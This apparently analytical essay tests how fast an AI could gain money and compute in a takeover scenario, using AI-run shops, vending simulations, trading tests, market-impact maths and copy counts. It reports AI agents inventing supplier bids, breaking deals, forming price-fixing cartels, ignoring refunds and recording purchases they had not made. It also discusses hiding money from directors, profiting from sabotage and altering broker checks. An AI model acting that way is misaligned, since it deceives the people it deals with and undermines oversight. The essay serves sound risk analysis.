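| 7 days | $21 billion | $5.6 million |
| 10 days | $10.7 trillion | $8.6 million |

Once the business reaches its ceiling, it adds a constant $1 million a day. That is 50% of the total when the team has $2 million but only 1% when it has $100 million. By the tenth day, a forecast that ignored the ceiling would be more than a million times too high.

The starting sum matters little in a business like this. Three $333,000 rounds a day are enough to earn the $1 million, and an agent that starts with $10,000 can build up to rounds of that size in about 40 hours, so having the trading company's $10 million budget would save it less than two days. The budget would be more useful in a business with large upfront costs, such as filmmaking.

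How quickly customers pay affects the agent's growth much more than its profit margin does. Business customers often take 30 days. If the agent doubled its money in each round but waited 30 days for each payment, it would need 199 days to turn $10,000 into $1 million. If customers paid after eight hours but each dollar spent on computing brought in only $1.20, the same growth would take about eight and a half days.

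Even in the story, income doesn't keep doubling every eight hours, as it does with piecework. The media company's income grows tenfold between the first month and the third, which means it doubles about every 18 days. That is extremely fast for a company of its size, but 54 times slower than the piecework rate.

### What sets the ceiling

A business can't take in more than its customers are willing to spend, and Mechanical Turk is a small market. In 2018, Djellel Difallah and colleagues estimated that about 2,000 people were working on it at any moment, and Kotaro Hara and colleagues found that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. If both figures are right, all the workers together earned roughly $100,000 a day. This estimate is rough, but Tegmark's ceiling of $1 million a day is probably several times too high.

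Selling entertainment increases the most the system could earn, but viewers have limited time and money. At 49 cents an episode, the system would have to sell about 204 million episodes a day to earn $100 million a day. An audience of that size can form quickly. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, though it was free to use. The story's viewers have to find the website, like what they see and enter their card details within three months.

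When one market is full, the system can move to another, as the Omegas do. Their $100 million a day is $36.5 billion a year, about 0.03% of the world's output, so the size of the whole economy is far from limiting them. Their growth depends instead on how fast they can enter new markets. A superintelligence might design a product in an afternoon, but it would still need people to test the product, buy it and tell others about it.

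The story mostly leaves out rivals. Nobody else in it has anything like Prometheus, so other media companies can't match its prices or quality. In December 2026, a company that wants a recording transcribed can buy the service directly from any of several AI developers. If three sellers can each do a job for 50 cents' worth of computing, none of them can charge a dollar for long. A system earns unusual profits only from work that its competitors' systems can't do, and if they are six months behind, those profits last about six months.

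In a simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, three models ran competing vending machines and bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once they had agreed (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

But AI sellers might learn to keep prices high together. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. If cartels like these held in real markets, competition between similar AIs would lower profits less than the transcription example suggests. Price-fixing is illegal, so it would also give the authorities a reason to investigate the company.

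### Project Vend

Real businesses run by AI have so far earned very little. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and started with a sum of money that it had to avoid running out of. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, which Claudius wasn't told.

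Claudius lost money. When somebody offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes, which had become a fad in the office, for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end its discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

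A second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the shop improved with better tools and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. The shop expanded to New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a week anymore. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

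Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started to make money in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

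People also had to keep the agents out of legal trouble. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase.

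Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly found that the company's agents used their tools well and coped with small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also built a simulation in which a model runs one vending machine for a year. It tests whether the model can keep pursuing a goal over thousands of small decisions. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

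Futurism gives scores from February 2026, when each model started with $500. The highest score since then comes from the July competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Claude Opus 5 as the winner.

| Operator | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 |
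| Claude Opus 5, against two rivals | $11,182 |
| A good human strategy, as estimated by Andon Labs | About $63,000 |

Claude Opus 5 made less than a fifth of what a good human strategy could earn, though the comparison is rough because the human estimate is for a vending machine without competitors. The estimate assumes a steady profit of about $206 a day for most of the year, because one machine in one place can sell only a limited number of drinks. Even a superintelligence could not turn $500 into a billion dollars in this simulation, so the scores measure how competently a model runs a small business, not how large a business it could build.

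Higher scores have often come with worse conduct. Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with the other models and ignored customers who were owed refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Cheating suppliers for a few hundred simulated dollars is not an attempt to take over, but these results suggest that owners who choose agents by profit will sometimes choose the less honest one.

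### AI-run shops in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to premises with staff. It opened a gift shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. The figures for the shop come from Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, and those for the café come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
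|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google's Gemini |
| Starting money | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Sales | About $25,000 in four months | About $5,700 in the first few weeks |
| Money left at that point | Just under $62,000 | Less than $5,000 |

Luna has access to the shop's bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported at the time that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. In four months the shop sold about 800 items and its AI bill reached about $26,000, or more than $32 per item. If that bill was paid from the original $100,000, the shop would have lost about $12,000 even if the AI had been free.

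Some of Luna's decisions would have hurt any shop. It wanted to replace price tags with a telephone that customers would use to ask for prices, but the staff overruled it. It charged $48 for a book with $25 printed on its label. When Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

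Mona was better at setting up a business than at running one. It arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports more than $4,000 in revenue in a promising first fortnight. Nearly a third came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it.

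Mona handled the daily ordering badly. The baristas had too much bread on some days and had to take sandwiches off the menu on others. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), citing Andon Labs' own account, notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Andon Labs says Mona forgot what it had already bought because a model can keep only a limited amount of text in view.

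Most of the café's early spending went on one-time costs, so its first weeks didn't show how well it would do later. But by November, customers were still making fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the cost of running Mona often matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

### How far these businesses are from the story

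Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, is optimistic despite these results. In June he said he doubted that people could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than AI does (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Fortune). He guessed that AI was about two years from being able to run a company like Walmart, but accepted that agents do worse as a business gets more complicated. When about 25 of Fortune's journalists gave one of his agents dozens of orders at once, it recorded purchases it hadn't made, then bought everything in a rush the night before the goods were due.

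Andon Market takes in about $208 a day, so matching the Omegas' $100 million a day would require about 480,000 such shops. The shop's small size also makes its agent, Luna, look worse than it is. Luna's AI bill is about $6,500 a month, similar to a human manager's pay, and might rise only a little if the shop sold ten times as much. A larger company could therefore make a profit with an agent no better than Luna.

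The shops also depend on people for much more than physical work. Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the shop's staff. A reporter who visited the shop for SFGate found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, although Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes that report and a clerk who felt that he was almost running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist.

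Robots are starting to do some of the physical work that people do. In August the Chinese retailer JD.com opened a Beijing coffee shop where robots make and serve every drink. *JD.com launches 24-hour unmanned coffee shop in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the shop sold 202 cups in one hour. Mona's café often sells fewer than ten items in a day, though its human baristas could easily make more. JD.com already had a well-known name and an app full of customers, and those would have helped Mona far more than robots.

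The Omegas avoided most of these difficulties by selling only digital products, so a gift shop is a harsh test of their plan. A model that confuses a soda called Olipop with a lollipop, as Luna did, may still be very good at writing software. These results also don't come from the best current models. Andon Market opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, and the $11,182 score dates from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September (Willison noted its very high scores on other tests). The losses are good evidence about the models that ran these businesses in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026 and weaker still about a superintelligence.

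More companies will soon try this. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a whole business to agents with access to email, telephone and banking. An agent running an established firm would have advantages that Luna and Mona lacked, such as regular customers and experienced staff. At the trading company, it would also have access to financial markets, where it wouldn't need to attract shoppers.

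However, whatever the agent earned would belong to the company. If profit rose from $2 million to $200 million, the directors would want to decide how to spend it. The agent would gain power from the money only if they let it choose what to buy, or if it could move the money out without their noticing. A sudden hundredfold rise in profit would attract attention, making it harder to move money unnoticed.

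## How much it could earn on financial markets

Financial markets look like the quickest source of money for the trading company's agent. Somebody on an exchange is nearly always willing to trade, and an order takes a fraction of a second, whereas a new shop has to wait for customers. The markets are also far larger than the businesses that AI agents have run so far. The Bank for International Settlements counted about $9.6 trillion of currency trades a day in April 2025. The agent would only have to predict prices slightly better than other traders, and it would need no premises, product or staff.

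A large order pushes the price against the trader who places it, so predicting the price correctly is not enough to make a fortune.

### Market impact

Suppose the agent wants to buy $100 million worth of a stock that trades at $50 a share. The people selling at $50.00 may be offering only a few hundred thousand dollars' worth in total. Once the agent has bought those shares, it has to pay $50.01, then $50.02, and other traders raise their prices when they notice a heavy buyer. The price change that a trader's own order causes is called market impact.

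The square-root rule gives its approximate size. Let Q be the value of the order, V the value of all trading in the share in a day, and σ the share's daily volatility, which is the typical size of its daily price move. Then

impact ≈ c × σ × √(Q/V)

where c is a number not far from 1. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, but the trader pays that on four times as many shares, so the total cost is eight times as high.

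Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the rule on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and estimated c at between 0.34 and 0.69. Other researchers have found the same pattern on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, according to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), and in Bitcoin, according to the review *Market Impact* (2022). Researchers still don't agree on why the rule holds.

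Suppose the agent knows for certain that a share will rise 1% today. The share's daily volatility is 2%, and $1 billion of it trades each day. If c is 1 and the agent pays the full price impact on its whole order, its profit is Q × (1% − 2% × √(Q/V)).

| Order | Impact | Gain left after impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | 0.80% | $80,000 |
| $50 million | 0.45% | 0.55% | $276,000 |
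| $111 million | 0.67% | 0.33% | $370,000 |
| $200 million | 0.89% | 0.11% | $211,000 |
| $250 million | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |

The most profitable order is one ninth of the day's volume, or about $111 million. The order's own effect on the price removes two thirds of the gain, so the agent earns about $370,000 from its perfect knowledge.

This figure is rough. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the rule works well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, so $111 million is at the edge of its range. Applying the full impact to every share makes the profit estimate too low, since the agent buys the first shares more cheaply. With Vasaikar's lowest value of c, an order of $100 million would earn about $785,000. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of selling, which would reduce the profit. If selling moves the price as much as buying did, the most profitable order falls to $28 million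 and the profit to $93,000.

The agent can't get around the rule by splitting the order among a thousand copies of itself. *Co-impact* studied large orders that arrive on the same day and found that the market responds to their total.

### More shares, more borrowing and longer forecasts

A thousand shares like this one would together be roughly the size of the whole US stock market. If the agent knew each of their moves and made $370,000 a day from each share, it would earn about $93 billion over the 252 trading days in a year.

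No trader has such knowledge. Profit falls steeply as forecasts get worse, because under the square-root rule the best possible profit is proportional to the cube of the gain the trader expects. The table assumes that every share rises or falls 1% each day and that the agent guesses the direction correctly some of the time.

| Correct guesses | Expected gain | Best order | Profit per trade | Yearly profit from 1,000 shares |
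|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | $111 million | $370,000 | $93 billion |
| 75% | 0.5% | $28 million | $46,000 | $12 billion |
| 60% | 0.2% | $4.4 million | $3,000 | $750 million |
| 55% | 0.1% | $1.1 million | $370 | $93 million |

Profit rises with the cube of forecast quality, so a superintelligence whose forecasts were twice as good would earn eight times as much. But the money would come from other traders, who would lose $93 billion a year to someone who was always right. They would soon trade less or demand better prices.

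The agent also needs money to trade with. Suppose the directors let it use $10 million, and it puts $500,000 into each of 20 stocks that it knows will rise 1%. It keeps a gain of about 0.96% after the effect of its own trades on prices. If it did this every day and added more stocks as its money grew, the $10 million would double every 73 trading days and grow about elevenfold in a year. That would be an exceptional return, though much slower than the three doublings a day in the story of the Omega Team.

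An agent that borrows a dollar for each of its own doubles its money in about half the time it would take without borrowing, until its trades are so large that their effect on prices limits its returns. Borrowing also makes mistakes more dangerous. An agent that borrows nine dollars for each of its own loses everything if its investments fall 10%.

Derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, let a trader take a large position with a small deposit. Some derivatives markets can also absorb very large trades with little effect on the price. If a contract on a share index trades $400 billion a day with a volatility of 1%, a trader who knows that it will rise 0.5% could make about $74 million. But that would take a $44 billion position, and a 5% deposit on it would be $2.2 billion. Derivatives on a single company's shares are less useful for limiting the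 effect on the share price, because the firms that sell them usually protect themselves by trading the shares.

The agent could earn more from forecasts that look further ahead. Suppose it knows that the share in the first example will rise 10% over the next month, or 21 trading days. It could buy $2.1 billion of it, 10% of the month's volume. The rule gives an impact of 2.9%, which leaves a profit of about $149 million. Trading on perfect daily forecasts for the same month would earn less than $8 million. But the agent would need $2.1 billion to begin with, and it could compound its money only twelve times a year. Forecasts a month ahead also depend on events that nobody has planned yet, so greater intelligence may improve them less than it improves daily forecasts.

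### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has the best long-term record of any known investment fund. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them, with total trading profits of more than $100 billion. The fund used computers to find small patterns in prices and made enormous numbers of trades. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, as saying the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades.

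At 66% a year, $10 million would take about 14 years to grow to $10 billion. Renaissance's Medallion fund has stayed near that size because the firm pays out profits each year instead of reinvesting them all. Renaissance also made outside investors leave, so people at the firm now own most of the fund. A second $10 billion would earn much less than the first, because larger orders on the same price patterns would move prices against the fund and shrink its gains.

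Renaissance's Medallion fund earns about $6.6 billion a year at its full size, which is a fortune for a company but not enough to dominate a country. A superintelligence might find patterns that Renaissance missed, and better forecasts would justify larger orders, but it would also compete with Renaissance and every other fund that uses AI. Medallion's record is good evidence that markets can make a small, clever group very rich, though doing so took three decades.

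### What AI systems earn in trading tests

Current AI models haven't shown that they can forecast prices better than other traders. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. Four of the six lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the closing balances.

| Model | Closing balance |
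|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the six turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Two weeks is too short to tell how much of each gain or loss was luck.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers a far larger group of 3,505 agents. They traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on jokes and publicity, with users' real money for three weeks in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account lost half its money. A fee of 2.3% on every trade made this test unusually hard.

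Fees don't explain the losses in the second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied. From June these agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives at live prices, mostly with pretend money. In one week in August, 15% of them were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders. Many of the agents had been in profit earlier. About 43% of all positions rose at least 3% within a day, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 of the agents' decisions with leading models and found no clear difference in quality between them.

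Agents that make money may do so only because they own shares in a rising market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized models on US share prices from 2020, 2022 and 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that the market and common investment styles can't explain. The agents also did no worse when Wang took away their news.

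Wang shows how easily a test can overstate a trader's profits. One simple rule bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. It seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched news to prices by date, but it lost 0.07% when he matched them by the minute. Matching by date had let the rule trade at the closing price on news published after the close. Tests on past data can also overstate a model's skill if it has memorized what happened. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, it named the right direction 75% of the time.

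Some tests have gone better. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reports that an agent gained 13.5% on Tesla in about seven weeks while the share fell 14.7%. However, one share over seven weeks is weak evidence of skill. In Wang's experiment, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), several agents made money in live trading, but none was consistently the best.

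In these tests, a model mostly reads prices and news and picks something to buy, which is not how Renaissance made its money. It is more promising to have a model do research, looking for patterns in data and writing a program to trade on them. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reported that progress in mathematics had made models plausible helpers with such work. None of the trading tests included the strongest models of December 2026, so we can infer little from the results about what those models could do as researchers.

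### Trading programs that learned to collude

Trading programs might also earn more by competing less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which only two programs have access to an asset's true value. When both trade heavily on this information, the price quickly moves towards the true value and neither earns much. They both earn more if they hold back, although either could gain briefly by trading more than the other.

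The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. They tried random orders at first and gradually settled on the ones that earned the most. They could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to hold back. In one setting, they reached about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), with profits about 10% above the competitive level.

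A kind of punishment sustained the collusion. When Dou and colleagues made one program trade more heavily, the price moved, and in the next round both programs traded heavily and lost profit. Then both cut back their trading again. When the researchers hid the previous round's price from the programs, the collusion disappeared.

In markets with more random trading, the programs couldn't infer each other's behaviour from the price, but they still made extra profits. Large orders sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck, so the programs stopped placing them and never learned that they were worthwhile on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

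The investment writer Aaron Brown objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs had none (*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, 2025). The distinction matters in court because collusion without an agreement is largely legal, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Brown's objection doesn't change the result that the programs' profits rose.

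The more serious doubt is whether this would happen in a real market. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, under rules that never changed. Experiments with language models that set prices for goods suggest that collusion weakens as more agents take part. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two agents raised prices by 22% but five raised them by only 3%, and that cooperation broke down when language models faced Q-learning programs. Even if collusion worked, an extra 10% would matter far less to the trading company's agent than a slightly better forecast.

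### Two fast failures

On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Selling began at 2:32 p.m., according to the joint report by the two US market regulators. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster.

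In the episode known as the Flash Crash, many buyers had withdrawn by 2:45. The contracts had fallen more than 5% in less than five minutes when the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, but some shares were still collapsing, and a few traded for a penny. At its lowest, the Dow Jones share index was about 9% below the previous day's close. By three o'clock most prices were close to their earlier levels.

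If normal volume was about 2.5 million contracts a day and volatility was 2%, the square-root rule would have predicted that an order of 75,000 contracts would move the price by only about a third of a percent. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the rule applies to trading at a moderate pace in normal conditions. An agent that relied on it to trade billions quickly could lose far more than it expected.

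A software error nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers, and an old piece of code on the eighth started running again. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight was handling 212 small customer orders when its system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. By the time staff stopped it, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

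Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had a tool for monitoring risk but hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders, so the orders didn't stop automatically. Investors had to rescue the firm within days.

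At Knight's rate of loss, the trading company's $10 million would last about a minute. An agent with trading access could therefore ruin the company by mistake long before it earned enough to endanger anyone else.

### The limits now in force

Regulators and exchanges have since added or tightened several safeguards. The US versions work roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
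| Broker checks | Brokers must check orders against limits on price, size and credit before the orders reach an exchange. |
| Trading halts | Exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. A single share pauses for five minutes if its price leaves a set band. |
| Margin | Traders who borrow or use derivatives must leave a deposit. If losses eat into it and they don't add money, the broker can sell their positions. |
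| Position limits | Regulators and exchanges cap how many contracts one trader may hold in some derivatives. |
| Cancelled trades | Exchanges can cancel trades at prices far from the market. |
| Surveillance | Exchanges and regulators search trading records for manipulation. |

The SEC adopted the rule on broker checks in 2010 and first punished a firm under it when it fined Knight $12 million (Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*). The rule gives the trading company's broker a way to stop the agent, because the checks run on the broker's computers, where the agent has no account. If the company were itself a broker, as Knight was, the checks would run on its own computers, and an agent with administrator rights there might be able to change them.

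Cancelling trades protects the market more than it protects the trader who made the mistake. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the worst of the fall. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only a few of the affected shares, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

These safeguards make it hard to build a huge position quickly or unnoticed, but they don't cap what a trader may earn. A patient agent with good forecasts could still grow rich, at roughly Medallion's pace.

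### Profiting from events it causes

An agent could profit from events it causes, without having to forecast them. If it could shut down a company's computers or spread a false report, it could bet against the company's shares beforehand. A superintelligence might do this far better than people can, which is the main reason to doubt that Medallion's record sets a limit on what it could earn.

People have tried to profit by attacking a company and betting that its shares would fall. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club whose shares trade on the stock exchange. He had borrowed money to bet against the shares. His unusual trades led investigators to him within days, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

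Betting on a disaster shortly before it happens leaves a record with a broker, under a name. Large bets also move prices and stand out, especially in derivatives that few people trade. The profits stay in accounts that a court can freeze. Small bets spread over many markets are harder to spot, but they earn less, and repeated winning bets from one account just before disasters will eventually attract attention.

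But investigators can be slow. Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, tried to move prices by placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the Flash Crash. The authorities arrested him nearly five years after the crash. The risk of being caught years later might not deter an agent that needed its money for only a few months.

In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents told to maximise profit might end up coordinating to manipulate markets. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October, at a workshop organised by Canada's banking regulator, its central bank and others, 44% of participants named AI agents as the most likely current source of AI-related risk to the whole financial system.

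Others worry more about many firms using the same models. Analysts at the Bank for International Settlements wrote in January 2026 that this could amplify and speed up familiar financial risks. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that markets can absorb individual traders' errors when those errors are independent, but agents running the same model may all make the same error. Barton and colleagues saw something similar on 1 March 2026, when 1,544 of their 3,454 active agents, all running one model, bought the same memecoin within an hour.

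## Turning money into computing power and more copies

The fifth of the six assumptions is that the system turns its money into compute and people. Hiring people is fairly easy for an agent with a company's payroll, but compute is worth more to it than either staff or money, because with more chips it can run more copies of itself, run each copy faster or train a successor. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the supply of compute to almost entirely determine the pace of progress if models learn to improve themselves without human help.

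### What $1 million a day rents

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. At $2.50 an hour, one H100 costs $60 a day, so $1 million a day rents about 16,700 of them. The 200,000 chips in the Sable story would cost $12 million a day.

Chip rental prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100 chips actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By late November, the newer B200 and B300 chips cost $9.52 and $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median of $1.60 an hour in November among 75 providers' posted prices for chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100 and cheaper chips.

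| Chip and price per hour | Chips for $1 million a day | Cost of 200,000 chips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 chips, posted median, $1.60 | 26,000 | $7.7 million |
| H100, round figure, $2.50 | 16,700 | $12 million |
| H100, actual rentals, $2.74 | 15,200 | $13.2 million |
| H100, advertised, $3.53 | 11,800 | $16.9 million |
| B200, $9.52 | 4,400 | $45.7 million |
| B300, $10.85 | 3,800 | $52.1 million |

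The newest chips are a better deal than they look here, because each does several times as much work as an H100.

At $2.50 an hour per chip, the trading company's whole $10 million annual office budget would rent about 460 chips. Profits like those of Renaissance's Medallion fund, about $6.6 billion a year, would rent 300,000.

### How many copies the chips could run

Developers of the leading models don't publish the models' sizes, so any count of copies depends on a guess. Suppose the model's file contains a trillion numbers and takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 16 has 1,280 gigabytes, with 280 left after loading the file. The group can use that one file to work on many separate tasks at once, and each task counts here as a copy. If each copy needs 3.5 gigabytes for its working notes, the group can run 80 copies, or five per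 chip.

A group of sixteen H100 chips running 80 copies of the AI has to read nearly all of its memory each time it adds one token (a word or part of a word) to every copy's output. It can do this about 40 times a second, which limits each copy to roughly 30 words a second. With twice as many chips for the same 80 copies, each copy could run nearly twice as fast. The owner of a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between running more copies and running each copy faster.

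| Assumed model | Chips per group of 80 copies | Copies on 16,700 chips | Copies on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte | 16 | 83,500 | 1 million |
| One terabyte, nearly twice as fast | 32 | 41,750 | 500,000 |
| Five terabytes | 80 | 16,700 | 200,000 |

In the first row, a copy costs 50 cents an hour, or about $4,400 a year. The agent could run 27 such copies for the $120,000 that one office employee costs. Copies also work 168 hours a week, so 83,500 of them put in as many hours as about 350,000 full-time employees.

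The copies might achieve much less than 350,000 people would, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as the shopkeeper and the chief executive did in Project Vend, and many jobs don't go any faster with more workers. But a system could use all of its copies to search every company's accounts for a weakness, or to write to every supplier at once.

### Karnofsky's argument

An AI that can run enough copies of itself may not need to be superintelligent to take control. The best-known statement of this argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies.

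Using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 5% of the world's working-age population, and these copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks people should worry about so many skilled workers trying to bring down civilisation, even if they could act only through the internet.

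The argument can be tested with current hardware. Suppose a developer trains the one-terabyte model on 200,000 H100s for 100 days, which would cost $1.2 billion at $2.50 per chip-hour. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training uses 40% of that, the run takes 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Afterwards the same chips could run a million copies for 100 days, or about 274,000 copies for a year.

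That is roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's number. His estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy is fairly accurate, since with five copies per chip, each uses capacity that could otherwise perform 8 × 10¹³ training operations a second. Nearly all of the difference comes from the training run, which he assumed would be about 1,400 times larger. Running his 300 million copies on today's chips would take 60 million H100s, which would cost $3.6 billion a day to rent. With cooling, they would use about a sixth as much electricity as the United States.

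So an AI could not overwhelm humanity today through the number of its copies alone, but the copies could still match the workforce of a very large company. A million copies running around the clock would work as many hours as 4.2 million full-time employees, twice Walmart's workforce. The gap with humanity may also close. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, training runs would be 1,400 times larger in about five years, although the industry would have to keep finding enough chips and electricity.

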